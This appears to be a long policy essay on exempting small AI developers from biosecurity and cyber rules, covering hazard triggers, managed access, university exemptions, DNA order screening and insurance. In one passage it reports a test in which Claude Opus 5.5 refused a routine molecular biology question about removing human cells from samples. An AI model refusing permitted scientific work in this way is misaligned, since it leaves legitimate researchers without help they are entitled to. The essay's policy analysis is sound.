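The 100-gram exemption frees a laboratory from paperwork and inspections but not from the ban on weapons, so making even one gram for an attack is illegal. The exemption also doesn't cover a laboratory that makes the chemicals for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, however little it makes.

US rules on toxins also exempt holders of small amounts. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Toxin Guidance* exempts a research leader, doctor, vet or commercial manufacturer who never holds more than a set quantity of each toxin. The limit is 1 milligram for botulinum toxin, 1 gram for ricin and 10 grams for T-2 toxin, which comes from mould. An older table, *Maximum Toxin Amounts Excluded from Regulation*, set lower limits of 0.5 milligrams for botulinum toxin and 100 milligrams for ricin.

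None of these limits depends on the holder's revenue or headcount, the criteria for most small-business exemptions. A drug company with 50,000 employees has the same ricin limit as a doctor who works alone.

The unit of counting still matters. The Convention counts what a facility makes in a year, while the US toxin rules count what each research leader controls at any moment. Ten research leaders at one university could each hold 0.9 grams of ricin and stay exempt, even though the university would hold 9 grams in total. This resembles the problem of whether to measure a university or its separate labs.

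### What could stand for quantity in a file

A quantity limit works for ricin because ricin doesn't multiply. The viruses and bacteria listed in the US rules can multiply from a tiny sample, and the rules set no exempt quantity for them. A model is more like a virus than a toxin in this respect, because anyone who has one copy of its weights can make many more.

One possible substitute is the amount of hazardous data used in training. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest the rules for their tiers could depend partly on how much data an experiment collects. A lab that trained on 40 measurements of how viruses spread might then stay exempt, while one that trained on 40,000 would not. Measurements would be easy to count, but nobody has shown how many make a model dangerous, and a few very informative ones could matter more than thousands of poor ones.

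Another substitute is a model's improvement over those people can already download, which comes closest to the added harm that a corrective levy should charge for. But it requires testing both models, and a series of small improvements could each stay below the limit but add up to a large one.

Access is probably the most practical measure. A lab knows where every copy of a model is if five vetted colleagues use it on one server, but there is no limit on copies once the lab publishes the weights. A drafter could therefore apply light rules to a hazardous model while the lab keeps it under control, and withdraw the exemption before anyone outside gets the weights. The Federal Select Agent Program's toxin rules work somewhat like this. They exempt small quantities, but a person who transfers even a small amount must first check that the recipient has a legitimate need for it.

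### When the trigger takes effect

The earliest practical point to remove the exemption is before training, or even before anyone collects the data. Under the BDL proposal, the scientist in charge would classify the data before starting to collect it, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. A lab that learns this early that it will lose its exemption can choose different data, budget for an assessment or drop the project. But nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do, so an early trigger will apply to some models that turn out to be harmless.

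Evaluators know much more about a model once it exists, and the lab can still withhold it at that point. *The time window before biological AI spreads* calls the period before publication the embargo window and argues for governing it. Waiting does a university lab relatively little harm if it has a firm date for an answer. Without a firm date, the lab risks a rival publishing first, which gives it a reason to release its model before the review ends.

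Some dangers become apparent only after a model's release, for example when someone builds a better AI agent or publishes new data. A hosting site can then delete the model's weights, but it can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes the same point about hazardous data.

Several measures can still help after the weights are public:

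- The developer can stop publishing improved versions and warn the people who run services based on the model.
- Companies that sell AI agents can stop those agents from using it.
- Data providers can restrict new data that would make the model more dangerous. This is the one part of the data trigger that still works on a model already in circulation.
- DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health agencies can watch for outbreaks. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article published by the vaccine alliance, lists both among the points where governments can reduce the risk.

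A trigger that takes effect after a model's release should impose only duties that can still reduce the harm. Penalizing a lab in 2027 for a model it published in good faith in 2024 would not recall the model, and it might frighten other labs into publishing nothing. Remedies after release are weak, which is a good reason to put most of the effort into the period before it. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for layered defences before AI-enabled bioweapons become undeniably advanced or demonstrably effective. A trigger that requires proof of harm might take effect only after an attack.

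### Objections to an override

The cost of training a model doesn't indicate how much harm it can do, so a test can be worth the money even if it costs more than the training did. Testing can easily cost more, which seems absurd to a lab that spent $10,000 on training. Under the starting guesses in the earlier break-even table, a $50,000 assessment is worth the money for any model that adds more than a 1-in-400,000 chance of catastrophe. Most models fall well below that, so a cheap question about data or function should come first. Whether the lab or the state should pay for the test is a separate matter.

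A public list of the most dangerous models could guide attackers to them, and most can already be downloaded. RAND plans to publish only summaries from its observatory and to reserve the details for trusted government users. Officials using an override could similarly publish the criteria and the number of models that met them, and privately notify the developers of those models. But a lab that can't see how officials treated similar models will find it hard to challenge a decision. Bloomfield and colleagues want scientists to have a clear route of appeal to an independent body, which would be even more important if the list were private.

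The shortage of agreed tests is a serious problem for a capability trigger, but much less so for the other triggers. For example, a regulator can find out whether a lab trained on BDL-4 data without measuring what the model learned. Until the tests improve, a worrying result should lead to closer examination, and a reassuring one should not be enough to clear a model with other warning signs.

Vague wording may be the most common way an override does damage. A lab that can't tell whether it is covered may hire a lawyer, abandon a harmless project or ignore the rule. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policy for relying on scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Yet their own tiers cover data "reasonably anticipated" to give a model particular properties. They accept that the categories are preliminary, and propose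 an expert Pathogen Data Board to turn them into objective rules that name virus families, data types and quantities. Legislators should wait for that work, or commission it, before attaching penalties to the tiers.

Data access controls could also slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) notes that researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, two months before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Vaccine designers were already using studies of how the virus enters cells, which could have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. The genome alone would probably have been in BDL-1, available to anyone with an account, but delayed access to the other studies could have slowed the vaccines.

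The BDL proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak. In January 2020, an expert panel would have had to decide that the COVID-19 outbreak qualified before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. To avoid waiting for such a decision, an override could be suspended automatically, for instance for 60 days after a national health agency confirms that a new virus is spreading between people. That would help small labs join the response, but it would also weaken checks on models of a virus that is already dangerous.

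### A separate trigger for cyber models

The triggers for biological models work poorly for narrow cyber models. Data on software flaws is public largely because defenders need it to repair their systems, so restricting it would hurt them as well as attackers. A model's stated function is also a poor guide, because a startup that sells a flaw-finding tool to banks and a criminal who wants to rob those banks both need a model that finds flaws.

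The more useful distinction is between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Once a company knows about a flaw, it can usually repair it without a complete, working attack. Defenders sometimes build one to prove that a flaw is serious or to test a repair, but attackers depend much more on being able to build one. A cyber override could remove the size exemption for models that can build working attacks on up-to-date software with little human help, and keep it for models that only find, explain or repair flaws.

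A trigger based on exploitation would have covered few small developers in mid-2026, when the largest models were still clearly better at building attacks. It would cover more small developers as the abilities of large models spread to small ones, without legislators having to change a compute threshold.

Testing a model's hacking ability is easier than testing its biological capabilities, because an evaluator can set up a copy of real software on an isolated network and see whether the model breaks in, without endangering anyone. But the result depends heavily on the tools around the model, as AISLE's scanner showed, so the evaluator should include the best tools an attacker could plausibly add. The override should also apply to whoever sells the finished system, even a startup that trains no model of its own.

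Delaying release also gives much more protection against a model that finds software flaws than against one that designs viruses. Many software flaws lose their value to attackers once users install a fix, so a short delay can protect people permanently if maintainers use it to fix what the model found. The human immune system can't be updated in the same way. For a cyber startup, the override could therefore require a period of access for defenders before general release, followed by checks on customers if the startup keeps the model on its own servers. If it plans to publish the weights, it can't check who uses them, so the assessment before release has to be stricter.

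## Protecting academic research and open release

If a university lab that gives its model away loses its exemption, it can't raise prices or ask investors for money as a startup can, and its grants may not cover a levy or the cost of compliance. US rules cap the administrative costs that universities can recover from federal grants at 26%. COGR's *Research Security and the Cost of Compliance* (2022), a survey of research universities, argues that the cap effectively rules out reimbursement for new duties.

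### What open release is worth

Open tools let scientists check and extend one another's work. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), Rivera (2025) credits AI design tools with speeding up the development of antibodies and antivenoms. Companies also benefit from open models. According to Instrument Business Outlook's *Benchling Launches Model Hub, Putting Scientific AI Models Inside the R&D Workflow*, the software company Benchling offers its customers several, including OpenFold 3-preview, which a Columbia University lab helped develop.

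The release of AlphaFold 3 shows how closed models hinder research. *Nature* published the paper in 2024 without the model's code, and even the peer reviewers could not get it. In an open letter, other researchers objected that nobody could properly test the developers' claims, because outsiders could submit only ten jobs a day and choose from a fixed set of small molecules. They also expected scientists to waste time rebuilding the model, as had happened with AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind later let academics download the weights, a compromise that fell short of full openness.

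There is less evidence of the benefits for security tools. A volunteer who maintains free software could, without anyone's permission, run an open model as small as the one that found the FreeBSD flaw in AISLE's test, although an attacker could do the same.

Restrictions also turn away legitimate users. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes how two researchers asked several general language models about a method for removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weights models answered, and a molecular biologist gave the best two answers 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. One of those two cost five cents. The test had only one question and one marker, and none of the models was a design tool, but it shows how a safeguard can push an honest scientist towards a model with fewer controls.

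### How security rules have changed science

The closest precedent is US regulation of "select agents", the viruses, bacteria and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. Congress tightened the rules after the anthrax letters of 2001. Laboratories had to register, vet their staff, and document how they stored and moved samples.

Dias and colleagues (2010, *PNAS*) counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, tracked who wrote them and which institutions worked together, and divided the number of papers by research funding. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover. Morse reports the results in *Pathogen Security* (2015).

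| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (outside the rules) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If anthrax and Ebola papers had risen in cost only as fast as *Klebsiella* papers, $1 million would have funded about 11 anthrax papers and nine Ebola papers after 2002. The shortfall of eight anthrax papers and three Ebola papers is a rough upper estimate of the rules' effect, because other things also changed. Morse points out that the study didn't account for the type of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal experiments in high-security labs. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding for research on these microbes had grown quickly, and I expect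 new labs to spend a lot on equipment and training before they publish much.

The number of papers in the field rose, and more institutions and new scientists joined, though many of the newcomers soon left. International collaboration fell in anthrax research but not in Ebola research. The decline was in anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria, so the rules may have discouraged work that they barely restricted.

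Interviews show more clearly how the rules slowed research. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists took twice as long to do their work because of the paperwork, and that money for experiments went to cameras, guards and walls. Scientists had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same lab. In a separate survey from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers reported using research funds for security upgrades.

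A lab that trains a protein model doesn't need guards or walls, so these figures can't be used to predict what an AI rule would cost. The government's mistake in designing the controls is more relevant to AI. For years it applied the same controls to every listed microbe, however dangerous. Officials picked out 13 for the strictest security only after a 2010 executive order. In a later survey, 93.4% of the investigators thought that the government should regulate these agents, so scientists did not oppose regulation itself.

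The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) reports that the typical US academic researcher already spends more than 40% of their research time on administration. That figure comes from a survey of more than 11,000 researchers, according to Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*. The figure covers every kind of administrative work, so legislators can't use it to estimate how much time one more form would take.

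COGR surveyed 26 universities and research institutions about the cost of one set of rules, which require researchers to disclose their outside funding and foreign ties. The 22 larger institutions reported an average of $444,008 in actual and expected spending for the first full year, and the four smaller ones an average of $100,202. The smaller figure is 0.5% of federal research funding for a university that receives $20 million a year, and the larger is about 0.09% for one that receives $500 million. Four small institutions are too few for a reliable average, many of the costs were projections, and COGR represents universities that would like the government to pay.

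Universities may restrict research more than the law requires. The National Academies found that some small and medium-sized institutions try to avoid almost all compliance risk, and either add layers of approval or turn down research that carries even a slight risk. If an AI law left it unclear which models counted as dangerous, a cautious university could stop a lab that studies washing powder from publishing, even though the law exempted the lab.

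### How managed access works

Managed access is a middle option between publishing a model and keeping it private. The developer lets people use the model only after checking who they are, often through an API (application programming interface). API users send requests to a model on someone else's server and receive the results without getting the weights.

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, set out NTI's version, based on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. A developer would work through it roughly as follows:

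1. Judge how far the tool could help with misuse. The framework lists scenarios for eight types of tool, such as engineering a more harmful toxin with a protein design tool.
2. Consider a higher risk level if the tool uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms.
3. Decide whether users will get the full model or only an API.
4. Check users as strictly as the risk level and type of access require.
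5. Monitor use of the API, and limit by licence how far people can share a downloaded model.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

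In the lightest check, the developer automatically verifies a person's email address or phone number and looks for evidence that they belong to a relevant institution or group. To establish a reason for access, the developer might also hold a video call or inspect an identity document, and look for publications or other links to science. For a specific project, it would check the plans, for instance by reading grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the work.

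Checks that rely only on documents can fail. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to order plague bacteria from a supplier that served only established laboratories. The supplier shipped three vials. Its staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delay and described his planned experiments. Police then found the vials unopened in his car.

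The framework would restrict downloads of even the tools it rates "low risk" (level 2). Its example of such a tool is a large general model trained on varied protein or genetic sequences, with no laboratory validation. Anyone could use the model through an API, but only vetted users could download it. Many labs currently release models of this kind to everyone, so they would have to change how they publish them.

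### Whether academic labs can afford it

Rivera thinks managed access is the wrong control for current biological tools, mainly because of its cost. A lab would have to rent servers, build the API and maintain it for years, probably without extra funding or staff. It would also have to decide which applicants to trust, which biologists aren't trained to do.

The labour alone could be substantial. If 400 people a year applied to use a level 3 tool and each check took an hour, the lab would spend ten working weeks a year on checks for a model that might have taken four weeks to train.

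Rivera also objects that an API makes a tool less useful. Scientists often train a model further to suit their own problem, or connect it to other software, and both usually require the weights or code. Carter and Butchello reply that some APIs let users fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. This answers part of the objection, but a scientist who wants to change how the model works would still need the full version.

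The best answer to the cost objection is that labs don't have to run the service themselves. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free hosting. Rivera makes a similar proposal, that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories host high-risk models. National laboratories in NTI's case studies reported no difficulty with computing, legal work or checks on users, whereas small organisations worried about hosting and legal fees.

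A shared host could also check each person once instead of once for every tool. Rivera describes a "passport" of this kind in All of Us, a US government programme that holds health and genetic data. A researcher's institution signs an agreement, the researcher takes training and passes an exam, and the resulting approval covers later projects. If each of the 400 applicants wanted five tools from five labs, a passport would cut the time spent on checks from 2,000 hours to 400.

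Much of this infrastructure is still only planned. Jaime Yassif of NTI wrote in early 2026 that NTI would next define its risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans managed access for its own pandemic preparedness system. OpenAI already covers the access costs of vetted academic, non-profit and small teams that use its life sciences model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*. This support does not give labs a place to host their own models.

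Some of NTI's interviewees warned that foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government, and that some researchers might not want to identify themselves for fear that their interests would make them a target for funding cuts. Checks on affiliation favour people at rich, established universities over those at new or poorly funded institutions, particularly in poorer countries.

Money would not solve the career problem that restricting a model may create for academics. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion and tenure (permanent post) committees, reports that it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software, and that most still wouldn't count a managed release as a meaningful contribution. A young scientist who restricts access to a model may therefore get less credit than a rival who publishes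 one.

Most journals and many funders add to the pressure by requiring authors to make their data and tools openly available. A law that restricted a model could force a lab to choose between breaking the law and breaking the terms of its grant. Funders could fix this fairly easily by accepting managed access as compliance with their openness rules. A host could also report how many people used each model, which would give promotion committees a figure to consider. I think this remedy is plausible, but it depends on committees changing their habits.

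Rivera's remaining objection is that nobody has shown which tools are dangerous enough to justify the trouble of managed access. The objection weakened when the Global Risk Index rated 13 tools Red. It still holds for most tools, which is a good reason to reserve managed access for the few that an override identifies.

### Four rules for universities

A law can treat universities in at least four ways. To compare them, suppose a model flagged by an override needs a $50,000 hazard assessment before release. A university lab has trained such a model for $10,000 and wants to publish the weights. The lab's professor has also started a spin-out company to sell the model's predictions. A large drug company that needs a similar model offers to pay the university to train it, because the drug company would have to assess a model it trained itself.

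| Rule | University lab | Spin-out | Company that borrows the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption by institution | Publishes unchecked | Covered, but can leave development in the lab | Succeeds unless the law closes the gap |
| Exemption for research but not release | Trains freely, assessed before it publishes | Assessed before it receives the model | Gains little |
| Exemption for grant-funded work on the funder's conditions | Depends on having a grant and a careful funder | Covered unless its own grant qualifies | Fails if only approved funders count |
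| No exemption, public money to comply | Assessed at the state's expense | Assessed, with help while it is small | Assessed, and pays for itself |

Fully exempting institutions, as New York does for accredited universities engaged in academic research, is the simplest approach to apply because officials need only a list of universities. But it exempts even the most dangerous lab on a campus, which defeats the override.

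The university exemption is also the easiest for a business to exploit. The drug company could pay for a university lab to train the model and save $50,000. Legislators could withdraw the exemption when the university transfers its rights in the model to a business, but universities license inventions all the time, and harmless deals would lose the exemption too. The condition also wouldn't prevent the simplest workaround, in which the lab publishes the weights under a licence that allows commercial use and the company downloads them like anyone else, with no transfer of rights.

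Exempting research but not release matches the danger more closely, because the duty begins when copies leave the lab's control. The EU similarly excludes research done before a model reaches the market, although a free public download should count as a release even if nobody sells anything. Giving the weights to either the spin-out or the drug company would trigger the assessment, because both are outside the lab.

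The main task is defining "release". If a model is cheap to train, outsiders can recreate it from its code and training data, so publishing both is nearly the same as publishing the weights and should also count as release. Sending the weights to a peer reviewer under a confidentiality agreement should not count. Basic security requirements would have to apply from the start, because someone could steal a hazardous model from a poorly protected university server before the lab released it.

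An exemption that depends on grant conditions would put effective pressure on academic labs, because even a lab with no profits can lose its next grant. The funder could require managed access and pay for it in the same award, and CEPI is already considering contract terms on how its partners share models. However, a $10,000 model may not need a grant, since a student could train one on a spare graphics chip. The lab would then lose the exemption because it had no grant, even though it could least afford to comply. Funders also want visible results, which makes them imperfect judges of whether to hold a model back. The law would have to name the funders that qualify, or a drug company could write its own conditions.

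Under the fourth rule, nobody is exempt, but the state pays labs to comply. This rule gives the regulator the most information about what universities are doing. If company-funded projects are ineligible for the money, a company gains nothing by working through a university. Legislators might, however, impose the duty without funding it. COGR's complaint about the 26% cap suggests that the payment has to be separate from ordinary grants. For the spin-out, support should taper off as revenue grows, so that one more sale doesn't cost it $50,000 in support.

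I would combine the second and fourth rules. Research would be exempt until release, and public money would pay to assess a model that a university wanted to publish. This would place no burden on most labs, because most models would never trigger the override.

### Publishing weights that anyone can copy

The case for checking a model before release is strongest when the weights are open, because nobody can recall the copies and, as Carter and Butchello point out, users can remove built-in safeguards such as screening systems. This is as true of a ten-person lab as of Google, and the lab has fewer people to notice a mistake before release.

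Filtering the training data is the safeguard that best suits small labs, because it requires no server and no checks on users. It also seems to leave models nearly as useful to ordinary users. Rivera reports that leaving out hazardous data did not significantly reduce the general performance of ESM3's open version or of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that filtering weakened protein models in the intended area while leaving their other abilities mostly intact.

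But AISI also found that the effect of filtering may not survive further training, as the fine-tuning of Evo 2 had suggested. Filtering usually takes more computing to undo than safeguards added after training, so it may stop a casual user. It is weak protection against a skilled user who has the missing data, and a lab should not be able to skip an assessment just because it filtered its training data.

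Supporters of open release answer that restricting one lab achieves little if similar models are already public elsewhere. They have good evidence from the cyber and language model markets. Chinese companies publish strong general models, and the researchers whose question Claude refused got an answer from DeepSeek in under four minutes. In biology, a national rule would not bind a foreign lab, and coding agents can already rebuild some published tools cheaply. A country that restricted its own universities could lose their research without removing most of the risk.

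That argument is convincing for another protein structure predictor trained on public databases, since a determined outsider could download or rebuild something similar. It is much weaker for a model trained on a lab's own unpublished measurements of how mutations change a virus, because people abroad don't have those measurements. The small lab's release could be what makes the model's ability public everywhere.

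Assessors should therefore ask what a skilled outsider could already do with public models and data, and how much this release would add. They should compare the model with tools people can obtain now, not with ones a foreign lab might publish some day. If the release would add little, the lab should be free to publish the model. If it would add a lot, the lab could still publish its paper, and also its code if retraining would be impractical for outsiders. Carter and Butchello think that code alone may be enough for others to judge a new method. The lab could keep the weights on a controlled server, where reviewers could test the model and access could still be withdrawn.

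## Covering small developers at low cost

Most labs may never trigger a hazard override, but a regulator still has to find the few that do. The obvious way is to ask every small developer a few questions. This has to cost far less than the $50,000 hazard assessment, because nearly all the developers will describe harmless models.

### Six light duties

The costs in this table are rough guesses, meant only to show their relative size.

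| Duty | Who acts | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration before release | Developer | $100, for an hour's work | Developers who haven't heard of the law, live abroad or lie |
| Self-assessment | Developer, using a free calculator | $500, for an afternoon | Honest misjudgements and shaded answers |
| Test paid for by government | Public laboratory or approved evaluator | $50,000 per flagged model | Abilities that have no agreed test, or that further training adds |
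| University committee | A specialist who serves the whole campus | $5,000 a lab, if a $150,000 post covers 30 labs | Startups and individuals |
| Levy of zero, with a duty to file | Developer and tax office | $200, for a one-page return | Models released before the return is due |
| Refundable deposit | Developer | $400 in lost interest, on $10,000 held for six months at 8% | Developers willing to forfeit it |

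Developers could state on a registration form what their model does, which model it builds on, what data went into it, and whether its weights will be public. An official who spent half an hour on each of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database would finish in about 15 weeks, so reading the forms would not take a large agency. Because developers of every size would have to register, this would also avoid the problem with Britain's cider exemption, under which officials don't know who the smallest makers are.

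The regulator can search new papers for models, as Epoch AI did, and compare the results with the register to find developers who failed to register. It should send a reminder instead of a fine the first time a developer misses a form, since most people who forget will have harmless models.

In a self-assessment, developers also judge the danger. RAND plans a calculator that will estimate a model's risk from its characteristics and how the developer intends to release it, and will point the developer to voluntary safeguards. A lab could presumably enter the same model twice, once with open weights and once behind an API, and compare the estimates. This comparison would probably help a ten-person lab more than a legal definition would.

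Labs would be tempted to skew the scores they give their own models if money depended on the result. A law could instead require them to file factual answers, such as which datasets they used, and let officials decide which models need a closer look. Officials can check a list of datasets against the published paper, but they can't easily check a developer's opinion of its own model.

The government should pay for tests only of flagged models. If tests were free to everyone, a cyber startup might request one just to impress its customers. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a body that would accredit evaluators, fund them and assign them to audits. Assigning evaluators would stop developers from choosing lenient ones. If the tests have a deadline, the law should not treat a missed deadline as approval,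 because an underfunded test centre would then approve dangerous models by default.

The labs on a university campus already share a biosafety committee that reviews experiments with dangerous microbes, and it could review AI models in the same way. US policy is moving towards holding institutions responsible. The director of the National Institutes of Health wrote in July 2026 that a new White House policy would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). However, the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, such as building a model, unless the work involves an entity such as a country of concern (Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026)). A committee would therefore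 probably need separate authority to hold back a protein model.

A levy set at zero keeps small developers in the tax records, as half-rate beer duty did for small breweries. Legislators could later raise the rate for flagged models without creating a new system. But tax officials can't judge whether a protein model is dangerous, and secrecy rules often stop them from sharing tax returns, so the law would have to let them pass the information in those returns to a safety regulator.

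A deposit avoids part of the judgment-proof problem because the government already holds the money it would take as a penalty. Developers must be able to meet the deposit's conditions before release, for example by getting a flagged model assessed. A university could post one deposit for all its labs, since a research grant may not allow a lab to tie up money this way. A well-funded startup, though, might choose to forfeit $10,000 to launch a month early.

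### Screening DNA orders

Legislators can also put the duty on a few companies that many developers or their users depend on. A virus designed on a computer can't infect anyone until someone makes its genetic material, and many scientists order DNA from specialist suppliers. If suppliers check the orders they receive, they reduce the risk from biological models of every size, including foreign models and ones people have already downloaded, without requiring any work or money from the developers.

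A supplier uses software to compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and checks who the customer is. A trained person reviews any order the software flags. The software is usually fairly cheap and the human review costs more, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026).

On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders compulsory for part of the US market. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A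 researcher who violates the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy does not cover privately funded labs, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, includes other criticisms from biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could split a dangerous order among several suppliers, and expected the policy to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford called the policy real progress but was unsure whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which must write the standards and test the screening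 software, would get enough money.

Current screening software might also miss new dangerous sequences designed by AI, according to a NIST warning cited by the Congressional Research Service. This is a serious gap for a drafter who hopes screening will make up for exempting small labs, because many biological design tools are made to produce unfamiliar sequences.

### The screening bill and the open letter

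The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026, would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. The rules would have to include a way to spot orders split among suppliers, which is Esvelt's concern, and random tests in which officials or contractors try to get a dangerous order past a supplier. A court could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual and $750,000 against a company.

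The bill has no exemption for small suppliers, so a two-person company would have the same duties as the largest firm. Relief depends on hazard, and suppliers could skip customer checks for clearly harmless sequences and offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record. An AI law could copy both ideas. It should not copy the penalty clause word for word, because that clause refers to a grace period in subsection (a)(5)(C), which does not exist.

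The bill had not passed by 12 November, and neither had H.R. 10197, a House bill on the same subject that went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. In July, the House passed a weaker bill, H.R. 3029, which would have NIST bring companies together to write voluntary standards (House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*).

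An open letter in June 2026 asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory before the session ended. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did executives of several DNA suppliers and David Baker, who directs the institute that released RFdiffusion3. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter, describes the evidence on present-day danger from AI as mixed but argues that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI. So far the signatories have only the November policy, which covers federally funded buyers.

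The AI companies gave up little by signing, because the duty would fall on somebody else. The suppliers that already screen would benefit from a law that binds cheaper rivals. These interests are a reason to be careful about who writes the standards, though they don't weaken the case for screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry capture of the regulator among the policy's risks. Hopkins also expects that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers, which would extend its reach without a treaty.

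### Computing providers and hosting sites

DNA screening does not protect against narrow cyber models. An attack on software is itself software, so an attacker can use the model's output without ordering any material. A drafter who wants to regulate these models through larger firms has to consider the companies that supply computing, host models or sell access to general models.

A cloud computing provider knows who rents its chips and for how long, so it could send the registration form to every customer whose use passes a set amount. But a training run as small as RoseTTAFold's looks like many other jobs. The provider can't tell whether the customer is modelling enzymes or viruses without inspecting the data, which a drug company would resist. A lab with its own chips doesn't need a provider. Cloud bills are therefore more useful for checking the figures a developer reports than for finding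 dangerous developers.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish models for others to download, are better placed to check registration because they handle the model when it is released. A law could require large hosts to ask for a registration number before they publish a biological design tool or a cyber model. This would add no burden for the developer beyond registration itself, and the host would need an extra field on its upload page and some staff to settle disputes. This check would catch forgetful developers more often than malicious ones, who could put the file on their own website or a foreign host.

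Companies that sell access to general models can watch for customers who use them to build attacks. They can't monitor a startup that runs an open-weights model on its own chips, so only a duty on the developer or seller itself can cover that case.

### Insurance and the university reactor scheme

A law could require developers to insure against the harm their models cause, with the government covering losses too large for insurers. Supporters often cite nuclear power. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a power reactor buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators can owe up to $165.9 million for each of their covered reactors. The insurance and these payments together provide about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

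*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the government as covering a third layer above these two and proposes a similar structure for AI. But if damage from a power reactor accident exceeds the limit, the statute requires only that Congress review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public fully.

University reactors have a separate scheme, which is closer to what a small AI lab would need. Subsection (k) of the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* applies to non-profit educational institutions with licences for educational activities:

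- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must exempt the university from the requirement to carry insurance or other financial protection.
- The university is responsible for the first $250,000 of public liability from an accident.
- The government covers liability above that, up to $500 million per accident, including legal costs the NRC approves.
- If a state university is immune from being sued, the government still pays as though it were not, so victims don't lose out.
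- The university may waive the exemption.

The scheme covers licences issued by the end of 2065. The NRC's *§ 140.71 Scope* confirms that these universities are not required to have financial protection and excludes federal agencies from this part of the rules.

The exemption is only financial, so the university still needs a licence for its reactor. A similar scheme for AI would free a lab from buying insurance but still require an assessment before the lab released a flagged model.

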